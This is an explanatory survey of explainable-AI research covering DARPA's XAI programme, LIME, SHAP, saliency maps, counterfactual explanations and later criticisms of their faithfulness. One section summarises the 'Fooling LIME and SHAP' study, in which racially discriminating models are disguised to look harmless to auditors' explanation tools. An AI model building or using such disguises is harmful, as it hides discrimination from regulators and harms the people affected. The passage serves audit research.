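# Explainable AI in retrospect: the main criticisms and what human-AI collaboration requires

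## What was explainable AI meant to achieve, and how do its methods work?

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is a branch of AI research that aims to make the outputs of AI models understandable to people. It deals mainly with machine-learning models, which derive their behaviour from data rather than from rules written by a programmer. Examples include a classifier that sorts medical scans, a model that estimates whether a borrower will repay, and an agent that has learned a video game by trial and error. Such a model may predict well even though nobody can follow how it gets from input to output. Most XAI methods leave the trained model unchanged and use a separate procedure to explain a prediction. Researchers call the result a post-hoc explanation. Some researchers instead build interpretable models, which are simple or structured enough for their intended audience to follow the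 computation directly.

A model is a black box to people who cannot follow its route from input to output, either because it is too complex or because its owner keeps it secret. Complexity sets in early. Druce, Niehaus and colleagues (2021), in *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models*, start from a formula for rent: 2.1 times the area of an apartment, plus 0.6 times the number of bedrooms, plus 500. Anyone can read off that a larger apartment costs more. They then send the same two inputs through two intermediate quantities:

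- z₁ = 0.4 × area + 0.8 × bedrooms − 232
- z₂ = 1.4 × area + 2.8 × bedrooms − 500
- rent = 0.2 × z₁ − 0.4 × z₂ − 125

Few people will notice that in this version the rent falls by 0.48 for each additional unit of area, though a line of algebra shows it. A deep neural network may have millions of intermediate quantities, with a non-linear function between layers, so the algebra no longer simplifies to a short formula.

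Older AI systems were less opaque. DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), the call for proposals that opened the US defence research agency's programme on the subject, presents opacity as a by-product of success. Early systems drew logical inferences over symbols that people could more or less read, and could print a trace of their steps, but they were expensive to build and failed too easily in real settings. The learned models that replaced them worked better but left no such trace. Even the older systems' traces, which summarised their inner workings, did not give users the understanding they needed, according to Gunning and Aha (2019) in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*.

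### What DARPA promised

David Gunning managed the programme, which DARPA announced in August 2016 and ran from 2017 to 2021. It aimed to help end users "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI systems. DARPA wanted people to trust a system where it works and doubt it where it fails, not simply to trust it more. The intended end users depend on a model's output but did not build the model. One of DARPA's examples is an intelligence analyst who must decide which of an algorithm's alerts deserve further work, knowing that many are false alarms. Another is an operator who tests an autonomous vehicle and must judge which missions it will be useful for.

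DARPA outlined three technical strategies. "Deep explanation" meant changing neural networks so that they learn features people can name, or training a second network to put explanations into words. "Interpretable models" covered short lists of rules, causal models and other structures that a person can inspect. "Model induction" meant using a program to experiment on any model from outside and infer a simpler approximation of it. DARPA assumed that the most accurate models tend to be the least explainable, and it wanted options all along that trade-off. Post-hoc explanation was therefore only part of the original plan. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* that the programme still made post-hoc methods mainstream and left interpretable designs as an afterthought.

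The programme was based on a theory of how explanations work, which a team led by the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition drew as a chain. The user receives a decision with an explanation. The explanation improves the user's mental model, or picture of how the system works and when it fails. A better mental model improves performance on the task and leads to appropriate trust. Each link is an empirical claim that can fail while the others hold. For example, a person may understand a system well but be too busy to use that understanding.

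DARPA therefore planned to test explanations on people. According to Gunning and Aha, teams would compare users of a system that explained its outputs, users of the same system with its explanations switched off, users who saw only partial explanations, and users of a conventional state-of-the-art system. They would measure users' satisfaction, their ability to predict what the system would do in new situations, their success at the task, and their ability to tell when to rely on the system. In the announcement, DARPA had also hoped that users could find and correct a model's errors, but conceded that this was beyond most machine learning of the time.

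### Who wants an explanation

"Explainable" and "interpretable" have no agreed definitions. Afroogh and colleagues find that some writers use the two words interchangeably, some distinguish between them, and some combine them in phrases such as "interpretable explanations". Gunning and Aha report that DARPA chose "explainable" over "interpretable" or "transparent" partly to signal its interest in the psychology of explanation. Herrera (2024), in *Attentiveness on criticisms and definition about Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, reviews an attempt to define the terms using dictionaries, in which every candidate term leads back to the verb "understand". He observes that this does not settle the definitions, because a programmer, a doctor and a patient understand the same system in different ways.

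Four audiences recur in this literature. Developers want to find faults, such as a classifier relying on a hospital's watermark or an agent failing when the scenery changes. They can tolerate long, technical output and can check an explanation by altering the model and running it again.

A professional user, such as a doctor, a loan officer or DARPA's analyst, has limited time to decide a particular case. To judge whether to accept the system's output, this person needs some sense of the system's strengths and weaknesses as well as reasons for the output. The borrower or patient affected by the decision usually never sees the system, but may want to know whether the decision rested on a mistake or on something unlawful, how to challenge it, and what to do differently next time. Regulators and auditors care less about any single case and want records and general properties that help them hold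 someone accountable. The European Union's AI Act, published in July 2024, puts high-risk uses under increased oversight.

Scientists often want to use a model to learn about the world, which adds a further complication. Freiesleben and König (2023), in *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!*, ask researchers to state whether an explanation is about the model's prediction or the real quantity it predicts. The reasons a model expected a patient to relapse can differ from the reasons such patients relapse, but people can easily read a list of influential features as explaining both.

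### LIME

LIME stands for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin published it in 2016, and DARPA cited it as its example of model induction. The idea behind it is that even a very crooked curve looks nearly straight if one examines a small enough piece. To explain one prediction, the software goes through these steps:

1. It describes the input in parts that a person can recognise, such as the words of an email, patches of an image or the entries on a loan form.
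2. It makes many altered copies of the input, by deleting words, greying out patches or drawing new values for the entries.
3. It runs the black box on every copy and records the outputs.
4. It gives each copy a weight that shrinks with the copy's distance from the original.
5. It fits a linear model to the weighted copies, usually with only a handful of features, and reports the coefficients.

If f is the black box and g is the linear model, the fit minimises the sum over all copies z of π(z) × [f(z) − g(z)]², plus a penalty for using many features. The weight π(z) is often exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance of the copy from the original and σ sets the width of the neighbourhood.

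Suppose a loan score rises by one point for every 1,000 of income up to 50,000 and is flat above that. LIME gives a slope of about one point per 1,000 for an applicant who earns 30,000 and a slope near zero for one who earns 90,000. Both slopes are correct for incomes close to the applicant's. For an applicant who earns 48,000, the slope depends on σ, the width of the neighbourhood, because a wide neighbourhood includes incomes on both sides of 50,000 and gives a slope between zero and one point per 1,000. The black box does not determine the right width, so whoever runs LIME has to choose it.

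### SHAP

SHAP ("Shapley additive explanations"), which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, also gives each feature a number. Researchers call any explanation of this form a feature attribution. SHAP's rule for computing the numbers comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley worked out in 1953 how to divide a team's winnings among its members when they are worth more in some combinations than in others. Each member's share is the amount they add when they join the team, averaged over every possible order of joining. In SHAP, the features are the members, and the winnings are the difference between the model's prediction for a case and the prediction one would make knowing nothing about the case.

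Suppose that a loan model gives an applicant a score of 70. With no features known, the expected score is 40. With income alone it is 60, and with existing debt alone it is 30. Two features can arrive in two orders:

| Order of arrival | Income adds | Existing debt adds |
|---|---|---|
| Income, then debt | 60 − 40 = +20 | 70 − 60 = +10 |
| Debt, then income | 70 − 30 = +40 | 30 − 40 = −10 |
| Average | +30 | 0 |

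SHAP therefore reports +30 for income and 0 for debt. These numbers add up to 30, the difference between 40 and 70. Shapley's rule guarantees this match for any number of features.

In general, write v(S) for the expected output when one knows only the features in the set S, and n for the number of features. The value of feature i is then

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

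where the sum runs over all sets S that leave out i. The fraction with the factorials is the share of all orders in which precisely the members of S arrive before i.

The number of sets doubles with each added feature, so 20 features give more than a million sets, and software for large models has to sample them or exploit the model's structure. A more basic difficulty is that most models cannot run on an incomplete input. To get the score "with income alone", the software keeps the applicant's income, fills in the debt with values from other people's records, and averages the resulting scores. It can draw those values from everybody or only from people with similar incomes, and the two choices can give different attributions for the same model and applicant.

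LIME and SHAP have different origins but are closely related. Lundberg and Lee showed that LIME's linear fit returns the Shapley values when it uses a particular choice of weights and no penalty.

### Saliency maps

The usual feature attribution for images is a saliency map, a heatmap over the pixels. *Xaitk-Saliency* (Hu, Tunison and colleagues, 2023) describes such maps as showing which input features an algorithm "paid attention to". The simplest version, the gradient map, shows why this description is loose.

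A neural network that classifies images computes a score for each class. During training, software calculates how the error would change with each internal weight and adjusts the weights a little. A gradient map uses the same calculus but holds the weights fixed and treats the pixels as the variables. The software computes the derivative of one class's score, say "dog", with respect to every pixel in a single backward pass through the network. For each pixel, it then takes the largest absolute value across the three colour channels and shows larger values as brighter.

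A bright pixel is thus one where a tiny change would move the "dog" score a lot. This sensitivity differs from how much the pixel contributes to the score. Suppose a score equals an input x when x is below 1 and stays at 1 when x is higher. At x = 2 the derivative is zero, so the map shows x as dark, even though lowering x to 0 would lower the score from 1 to 0.

Integrated gradients, a later method, fixes this defect. The software moves in small steps from a baseline, often a black image, to the actual image, adds up the derivatives along the way, and multiplies by the total change in each pixel. In the example, with a baseline of 0, the method attributes the full 1 to x. However, the user now has to choose a baseline, and a white one may well produce a different map from a black one.

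### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation describes how the input would have had to differ for the output to change. For example, a bank might tell an applicant, "If your existing debt had been 4,000 lower, we would have approved the loan." Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed the method for automated decisions in 2017. It appeals to lenders because they can explain a decision this way without disclosing anything about the inside of the model.

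To find one, the software searches for an altered input x′ that gets the desired output y and stays close to the actual input x. It minimises λ × [f(x′) − y]² + d(x, x′), raising λ until the output f(x′) is close enough to y. The distance d adds up the changes in all features, each divided by how much that feature typically varies between people. This makes 4,000 of debt and one year of age comparable. This type of sum favours changing only a few features.

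Usually many different changes would change the decision, such as less debt, a higher income, or a little of both, and someone has to choose which to mention. Druce and colleagues recall a philosophers' example in which some flowers died. The flowers would have lived if either the gardener or the Queen of England had watered them, but only the gardener belongs in the explanation. People make that selection without effort, but the team found no general way to automate it. Useful counterfactuals may also be expressed in different terms from the system's input. If a vision system missed a pedestrian, a useful counterfactual would mention brighter clothing, but the system's input consists of pixels.

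The choice also depends on what the person asking wants to do. Freiesleben and König give the example of age. Telling a rejected applicant "had you been ten years younger" doesn't help them get the loan, since they can't change their age. But if they want to contest the decision, it may be the most useful explanation the bank could give. A program that leaves unchangeable features out of its explanations gives better advice on getting the loan but may hide discrimination.

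### What the programme built and found

Eleven teams built explainable AI systems for DARPA, for image and video analysis, autonomous agents, or both. Their approaches had little in common. Texas A&M University trained simple models to imitate deep ones. A team at Rutgers University explained a model by selecting the training examples most likely to teach a user how it makes decisions. Raytheon BBN attached concepts such as "wheel" and "handlebar" to individual neurons, so that its system could name them when it identified a bicycle. DARPA gathered software from the programme in a public Explainable AI Toolkit (XAITK).

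Gunning and three colleagues published a retrospective on this work in 2021. About 12,700 people had taken part in the teams' user studies, some 1,900 of them under a researcher's guidance and the rest on their own, mostly online. Users preferred systems that explained their decisions to those that did not. Explanations improved performance only when the task was hard enough for users to need the help, and the effort of interpreting them could lower performance. They helped more when the AI was wrong, and were particularly helpful in unusual cases. Measurements of the same explanation could also change over time, which is a problem for any study that tests people only once.

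The preference is the least informative of these findings, since people may well like explanations that don't improve their decisions. The finding about wrong answers matters more for the original promise, because appropriate trust largely consists in noticing when the machine is wrong. DARPA reported that explanations improved performance under some conditions, but later experiments outside the programme have had mixed results on whether explanations improve decisions.

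Druce and colleagues' account of their project, led by Charles River Analytics, shows what lay behind such summaries. They began with an agent that played the Atari game Amidar about as well as a person. It dodged enemies at the last moment, and the team wanted to be able to say, for example, that it turned west because an enemy stood in the way. Their explanation software produced nothing sensible. After much debugging of the software, they tested the agent itself. When they removed enemies from the game or marked stretches of the board as already visited, its score plummeted. The agent had memorised good moves for the situations it usually met. The team judged that its actions had no explanation beyond that, and that any other explanation a method produced would have been made up.

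Their final study went better. Participants played a small scenario in the strategy game StarCraft II, in which two groups of five marines defend a base against waves of attackers. They could hand control of one group to an AI. The researchers had built faults into the AI so that it did badly in about a third of the waves. One fault made it stop shooting whenever an enemy stood in the bottom left quarter of the map and the number of marines was odd. After working through the explanations, participants understood the AI better, scored higher, and made better choices about when to use it. Some lured enemies out of the bottom left quarter to avoid triggering the fault. The team found no evidence of significant improvement without explanations.

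This supports the chain from explanation to mental model to performance, though under favourable conditions. The planted faults followed clear rules, so each had a short, true explanation. No such explanation existed for the Amidar agent. An earlier version with a more capable AI in a more complicated scenario had failed because nobody could explain that much behaviour to a non-expert in about an hour. Participants also needed an experimenter to guide them through the interface and had to read explanations aloud. Even so, wrong ideas persisted. Some players dismissed the AI after a few failures, and others understood a correct explanation but rejected it because they thought no human would fail that way.

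### Later verdicts

Researchers who have assessed the field since the programme ended have mostly been more critical of it than DARPA was. Freiesleben and König conclude that the field keeps producing techniques with no stated purpose, and that researchers who decided on the purpose first would also know how to test the result. Rosina Weber and colleagues, in *XAI is in trouble* (2024), find disagreement about the field's scope, loose definitions and inconsistent evaluation. They also find too little evidence for the field's usual motivation, which is that people distrust black boxes because they cannot see inside them and that explanations solve this.

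Herrera (2025), in *Reflections and attentiveness on eXplainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, wants to keep explainable AI but redirect it towards collaboration between people and AI, with explanations that users engage with mentally and that make clear what they explain, why, and for what purpose. Afroogh and colleagues consider post-hoc explanation of complex models fundamentally paradoxical and expect further reform to add to the confusion. They would rather have qualified experts verify and certify what AI systems do.

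## Do post-hoc explanations describe what the model computes?

An explanation is faithful to the degree that it matches what the model computes. Users cannot judge this by looking at the explanation, because a heatmap that highlights the bird in a photograph seems sensible whether or not the network relied on those pixels. Nobody has the true explanation of a deep network to compare it with, so researchers had to look for indirect tests. Most of the well-known evidence against LIME, SHAP and saliency maps dates from 2018 to 2024. In 2025 and 2026, researchers reported few new failures and mostly studied what else people would have to know about a model before an explanation of it could inform them.

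### Heatmaps of ruined networks

If a heatmap reflects what a network has learned, it should change when someone destroys that learning. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in two ways in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*.

In one test, they replaced the network's weights with random numbers one layer at a time, starting nearest the output, and redrew the heatmap after each layer until no learned weights were left. They did this to a large photograph classifier and to small networks that recognise handwritten digits or items of clothing. In the other test, they trained a network on images whose labels had been shuffled. A network can memorise shuffled labels, and theirs matched them for more than 95% of the training images, but it can only guess on new images. A method that draws much the same map for this network as for a properly trained one cannot be showing how images relate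 to labels. The team compares this to assigning diagnoses to CT scans at random, where explanations that stay the same cannot be explaining the diagnosis.

Plain gradient maps changed in both tests, as did the maps of GradCAM, which works from the network's last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation is a variant of the gradient map that gives cleaner pictures by discarding negative values on the way back through the network. It did badly because its maps stayed almost the same however many layers the team randomised.

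Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. After the team had randomised many layers, the outline of a bird remained visible, and the ranking of pixels by the absolute size of their attributions still resembled the original. When the team included the signs, which separate evidence for the class from evidence against it, the correlation with the original ranking dropped to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. With a black baseline, the method multiplies each derivative by the pixel's own value, so the photograph remains visible in the explanation whatever the derivatives are.

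Adebayo and colleagues also ran an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without any training or neural network. Its output looked strikingly similar to that of guided backpropagation, so people who judge heatmaps by eye can mistake an outline of the object for an explanation of how the network recognised it.

Later studies narrowed the result. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome depends on the images. It used pictures containing more than one object and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both passed, highlighting the object relevant to the network's task and giving visibly different maps for a random network. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that every method it tested that leaves the gradients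 unmodified responds to randomised weights, but warned that the result may depend on how they are randomised.

The test has become routine, and some researchers now conclude too much from it. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied it to a new image classifier, found little similarity between the maps before and after randomisation, and took this to suggest that the highlighted regions "are indeed what the model sees". A method that fails the test is useless for finding faults in that model, but passing shows only that the method's maps depend on the weights in some way, which would also be true of many wrong maps.

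### Models built to look innocent

LIME and SHAP do depend on the model, because they run it on altered copies of the input. Their weakness is that these copies can be unrealistic. For example, changing the entries of a loan form one by one can produce a 22-year-old with thirty years of credit history. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) plotted real records of criminal defendants together with LIME's altered copies and found that the two sets occupied visibly different regions of the plot.

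A dishonest company can hide discrimination from a regulator who queries its model using LIME or SHAP. A model can behave differently on realistic and unrealistic inputs, so the company can supply one that discriminates against real people but behaves harmlessly on the artificial records these methods create. LIME and SHAP will then largely describe the harmless behaviour.

The team tested this on 6,172 defendants from Florida, 1,994 American communities with their crime rates, and 1,000 German loan applicants. They started from models that decided purely by race or, for the loans, by gender. Then they disguised the models and checked how often a harmless feature took over first place in the explanation:

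| Data | LIME misled | SHAP misled | Decisions unchanged by the disguise against SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 100% | 84% | 91% |
| Communities | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| Loan applicants | 91% | 85% | 80% |

For one defendant, LIME's coefficient for race went from −0.42 to 0, and an invented feature unrelated to race received 0.42. The disguise against LIME left every decision unchanged. SHAP was harder to manipulate because its values must add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction, which tends to spread them over several features. When the harmless behaviour used two features instead of one, race stopped being the top-ranked feature for only 67% of defendants and 71% of communities. The disguise against SHAP also changed up to a quarter of the decisions, as the last column shows.

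Freiesleben and König object that a method isn't wrong just because it can be manipulated, as Herrera reports in his review. They are right in the sense that LIME's linear fit correctly describes how the disguised model treats the altered copies, but the regulator wanted to know how it treats real people. The same problem arises without any deception, because machine-learning models generally extrapolate badly, so a model's output for an impossible applicant is poor evidence of how it treats real ones. Defences against the attack are still being researched, and *SHLIME* (2025) uses the 2019 results for comparison.

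### Conflicting explanations of one prediction

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 almost always ran several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the results conflicted. Nearly all thought it pointless to compare the raw numbers, because LIME coefficients and Shapley values are in different units. They considered results to conflict when the methods named different top features, ranked them differently, or gave a feature opposite signs. One recalled a loan denial in which bankruptcy counted towards the denial in one explanation and against it in another.

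The team turned these complaints into measurements and compared six methods on four data sets. The amount of conflict varied a great deal:

- For a network that sorts news articles by topic, they compared the 11 most important words in each explanation. For most pairs of methods, fewer than one word in ten was in the same position on both lists.
- For a network trained on the defendants' records, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders (a negative correlation) for a number of cases.
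- For photographs, LIME and SHAP agreed well when both scored whole patches of the image, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradient maps over noisy copies of the image, had a correlation of 0.001 when they scored single pixels.

Krishna and colleagues then showed pairs of explanations to about 25 users of explanation tools, half of them academics, and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, people either followed an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or did not know how to decide. When explanations conflicted, they chose SHAP two times out of three. The team had chosen pairs with varying levels of agreement, so the study gives little evidence of how often users have to make such choices in practice.

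Some of the conflict arises because the methods measure different things. On the defendants' records, the plain gradient consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, and integrated gradients consistently agreed with another method that multiplies the gradient by the input, but the two groups disagreed with each other. A gradient gives the effect of a tiny change in the input, while integrated gradients divide the whole difference in output from a baseline among the features. Both can be correct for the same model and input, so this kind of conflict does not show that either method is unfaithful. "The most important features" has no single meaning, and the people in the study had no way to tell which meaning they needed.

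*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more, with developers controlling how much. This would spare users some confusion, but agreement is weak evidence of faithfulness, because LIME and SHAP can both indicate that race played no part in a decision that depended only on race.

### A decisive feature with a score of zero

Even a single explanation method, correctly computed on a model that wasn't designed to mislead, can leave its user with a false belief. In the earlier SHAP loan example, existing debt received a value of 0 although it changed the score by +10 when added after income and by −10 when added before it. The following model produces exactly those numbers. One applicant in five has a high income, half of all applicants have little debt, and income and debt are unrelated.

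| | Little debt | Much debt |
|---|---|---|
| High income | 70 | 50 |
| Low income | 20 | 50 |

The average score is 40. It is 60 for people with a high income and 30 for people with little debt. Our applicant has a high income and little debt, and scores 70. The explanation attributes +30 to income and 0 to debt.

Now suppose that the bank lends to anyone who scores 60 or more. With much debt, this applicant would have scored 50 and been refused. Having little debt was therefore decisive, yet debt receives a value of 0, the same as a feature that the model ignores. This is because little debt raises the score of people with high incomes and lowers the score of people with low ones. (Perhaps a low earner who already has a loan has shown that another lender was willing to lend.) Shapley's rule averages the two contributions, which cancel here. The 0 is correct as an average, but it is wrong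 to read it as "debt made no difference".

Huang and Marques-Silva have criticized SHAP at length, using cases where its values mislead people about the relative importance of features. Herrera reports that they worry that people still rely on software that estimates these values in settings where a mistake could do serious harm. An opponent might answer that such cases are easy to invent and that trained models are less prone to the problem. The extent of the problem is therefore both a mathematical and an empirical question.

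### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, considered a user who wants to know how the output changes when one feature moves a little and everything else stays put. An applicant asks this when deciding whether to pay off a debt. An engineer asks it when checking whether a watermark affects a diagnosis. The theorem covers every attribution method with two properties:

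- It is *complete* if the values for all features add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction over some baseline population: Σⱼ φⱼ = f(x) − E[f(X)].
- It is *linear* if, whenever the model is a plain sum of separate functions of single features, each feature gets the value it would get if its own function were the entire model.

SHAP and integrated gradients have both. Developers usually advertise these properties as reasons to prefer them.

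The argument is easiest to see with a model that uses only income. Completeness then requires the value for income to equal the applicant's score minus the average score. If the applicant scores 70 and the average is 40, income gets +30, whether the score rises or falls with income around the applicant's present salary. Any other value can be produced without changing the model near the applicant, by changing its scores for very different incomes until the average gives that value. Linearity extends this to models that take many features, because if a model uses only one of them, that feature must get the same value as it would in a one-feature model.

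To state the result, take two ways the model might behave near x, for instance rising and falling, and any rule by which the user decides between them from the attributions alone. Let the specificity be the probability that the rule correctly sticks with "rising", in the worst case over all rising models. Let the sensitivity be the probability that it correctly switches to "falling", in the worst case over all falling models. Then

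specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

A user who ignores the explanation and tosses a coin gets ½ for both, which already reaches this limit.

The theorem requires two conditions. The baseline must include examples outside the neighbourhood that the user asks about, and a single training record is enough. The family of possible models must be rich enough to combine any behaviour near x with piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. Ordinary neural networks of reasonable size meet this second condition, but linear models don't, and most attribution methods give the right answer for them.

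Bilodeau and colleagues' result about SHAP concerns the worst case, and they concede that training might produce networks whose attributions happen to be informative. To test this, they trained ten networks on each of eight standard data sets, moved single features up and down by a tenth of their range, and recorded how the output changed. SHAP and integrated gradients predicted these changes about as well as random guessing. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME could do better on simple tabular data, but no method did better on images. The team also proved that even for curves as simple as axⁿ − x with a random coefficient a, the sign of the attribution can be wrong for at least a quarter of the models.

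These results leave several options open. The team also proved that the plain gradient is reliable for sufficiently small changes. For larger changes, the user can vary the feature, run the model again many times, and see how the output changes, which is easy for anyone with access to the model. Another option is to score groups of features instead of single ones. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that when features are correlated, single-feature attributions fail even for some very simple functions, and that group scores can succeed there.

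Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that concludes from near-zero Shapley values that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on patients' survival in the trial, which does not follow from the values.

### When the model needs an irrelevant feature

The explanations discussed so far misled people about the model. When a model uses a suppressor variable, even a perfect explanation of the model can mislead them about the world. Stefan Haufe and colleagues have made this criticism of feature attribution.

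Suppose a scanner adds the same random error n to the brightness of every pixel in an image. A suspicious spot has brightness x₁ = s + n, where s is the signal of the disease, and an empty corner has brightness x₂ = n. The best possible model is x₁ − x₂, which equals s exactly. It gives the corner a weight of −1, the same size as the spot's weight. But the error is unrelated to whether the patient is sick, so a doctor who saw only the corner would learn nothing about the disease.

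Two patients have an equally strong signal, s = 3, and both s and n average zero across all patients. For the first patient, n is 2, so the spot measures 5 and the corner 2. If SHAP fills in missing values from all patients, it assigns +5 to the spot and −2 to the corner. For the second patient, n is −2, so the spot measures 1 and the corner −2, and SHAP assigns +1 to the spot and +2 to the corner. In the second explanation, an empty piece of background is twice as important as the lesion. Filling in values only from similar patients shrinks the corner's share but generally doesn't remove it.

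The explanation is faithful, since the model does subtract the corner and would predict worse without it. But a doctor or a scientist who takes the explanation as a list of signs of the disease is mistaken. They confuse explaining a prediction with explaining the quantity it predicts, a distinction Freiesleben and König draw, and a heatmap does not prevent this confusion.

Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, extend this point to the many fields where scientists now train a model on a phenomenon, explain the model, and treat the result as insight into the phenomenon. These scientists check the model's predictions against what happened and the explanation against the model. Neither check shows how the phenomenon itself is organised, even when both matches are perfect, as they are in the scanner example.

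Oh and Jin accept that a model's excellent record gives good grounds for believing its predictions, but they deny that it justifies claims about mechanisms. Those claims need outside support from an established theory, results from systems that scientists already understand, or an experiment on the phenomenon. With that support, an explanation can play the modest role of supplying a hypothesis worth testing, which is how careful scientists already use interesting attributions.

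### Narrower questions

The best defence of post-hoc methods is to accept most of these findings and argue that users misread the explanations. On this view, an attribution correctly answers a narrower question than its user had in mind. *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics* (Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg, 2024) develops this view most carefully. LIME and SHAP reduce a complicated function to a short list of numbers, much as an average reduces a large set of data to one number. People ask what an average can tell them, not whether it is the true explanation of the data, and they know that it hides, for example, how unequal incomes are.

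People easily misread even simple statistical summaries. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true, but researchers often mistake it for the probability that the null hypothesis is true. Treating a zero attribution as proof that a feature is irrelevant, or a zero attribution for race as proof that a model is fair, is the same type of error.

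But this defence concedes a lot. Bordt and colleagues hold that a statistic has an interpretation only if it captures an intuitive idea and the relation between the two is clear. In their view, counterfactual explanations qualify because they state what would have to change for a different result, but most feature attributions do not. When mathematicians in the 1930s tried to define what a machine can compute, their different definitions proved equivalent, which is good evidence that they had captured one idea. Definitions of feature importance have not converged in this way, as the conflicts between methods show. Bordt and colleagues also doubt that any single statistic could capture something as broad as trust, and they expect most explanations to be useful mainly to people with training in data science, a different group from DARPA's analysts and operators.

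The defence works well for the loan example and the suppressor variable, where the numbers are right and only the conclusion drawn from them is wrong. It also explains why methods that measure different things conflict, and it fits the impossibility theorem, which in effect identifies questions that a complete and linear attribution cannot be used to answer. It works poorly for guided backpropagation, because we can learn almost nothing about what the network learned from a picture that stays the same when the network's training is removed.

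To guard against disguised models, Bordt and colleagues recommend computing a measure of fairness, which is simpler than developing a better explanation. Slack's models decided by race alone. They could fool an auditor who looked at explanations instead of outcomes, but comparing their decisions for real people of different races would have exposed them at once.

A model can give favourable decisions to equal shares of two groups and still treat the groups differently, because one feature may favour a group while another penalises it. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, tests for this by training a second classifier to predict people's protected group from the SHAP values of the decisions about them. If the classifier does better than chance, the model treats the groups differently. This applies the statistical approach to a definite question,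 using many cases and a test with a known error rate instead of one person's bar chart.

### When an explanation carries information

A statistic can be correct, and its user can understand it, but it may still not rule out much. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025), from the same Tübingen group, offers a way to measure how much an explanation rules out. Suppose we know only the general family a model belongs to, such as decision trees. Learning the model's prediction for one case leaves only the members of the family that make that prediction. An explanation then leaves only those that would also produce that explanation. The team calls the explanation informative if it makes the remaining set less complex, not just smaller. They measure complexity by how well the functions in a set can fit random labels (the Rademacher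 complexity).

By this standard, most popular methods fail when one assumes little about the model. Gradients and counterfactual explanations are uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function. SHAP values and anchors (rules that mark out a region where the prediction should stay the same) are uninformative if it could be any decision tree. A gradient, for example, is like the slope of a curve at one point. Someone who doesn't know how sharply the curve can bend can't use that slope to infer its height even a short distance away.

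This also resolves an apparent contradiction with Bilodeau and colleagues, who proved that the gradient is reliable for sufficiently small changes. How small the changes must be depends on the curve, which the user of a black box doesn't know.

The 2025 paper also proves when explanations are informative, which the older criticisms did not. Gradients are informative if the model's slopes and curvature are known to be low, counterfactual explanations if there is a limit on how fast the output can change, and SHAP values and anchors if the model is a shallow decision tree. The developer can also enrich an explanation by guaranteeing that it holds for a whole neighbourhood of the case. The team started from the conjecture that a model with useful explanations for every input must already be simple, and they regard these theorems as a first version of it.

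The results concern tabular data and use a strict definition of "informative". If a bank says that it would have approved a loan with 4,000 less debt, the applicant can use that fact whatever family the model belongs to. But without a limit on how abruptly the model's output can change, the explanation gives no assurance about what happens if the applicant pays off 5,000 instead, or changes jobs in the meantime. So counterfactual explanations can have a clear meaning, as Bordt and colleagues argue, and still reveal very little about the model, as Günther and colleagues argue.

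The difference matters for the law because Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people affected by certain decisions a right to an explanation. Günther and colleagues find it hard to imagine that current local methods could satisfy this right. They suggest that developers disclose, with each explanation, how simple or stable the model is. An honest developer could do this for some models. But in the situation that Slack and colleagues describe, the company would have a strong incentive to claim that its model is stable when it isn't, so someone outside the company would have to check the claim.

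## Should interpretable models replace explained black boxes?

If only simple models have useful explanations for every input, as Günther and colleagues suspect, a developer who wants such explanations might as well train a simple model from the start. Computer scientist Cynthia Rudin had already urged this in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) for decisions that deeply affect people's lives, such as bail, medical treatment and credit. Her argument combines a logical claim about explanations with an empirical claim about accuracy.

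### Rudin's argument

1. If an explanation matched a black box perfectly, it would be equivalent to it, and people could use the explanation and discard the black box.
2. So if people still need the black box, its explanation must be wrong somewhere.
3. People cannot tell where. If an explanation agrees with the model in 90% of cases, a defendant doesn't know whether his own case is among the other 10%, so he can trust neither the explanation nor the model.
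4. An interpretable model needs no separate explanation, because people can follow its actual computation.
5. For most high-stakes decisions, an interpretable model can predict as well as a black box.
6. Developers should therefore use interpretable models for these decisions.

The small rent network from Druce and colleagues illustrates the first step. Algebra reduces its two intermediate quantities to a single formula, rent = 28.6 − 0.48 × area − 0.96 × bedrooms. The formula gives the same output as the network for every apartment, so it can replace the network.

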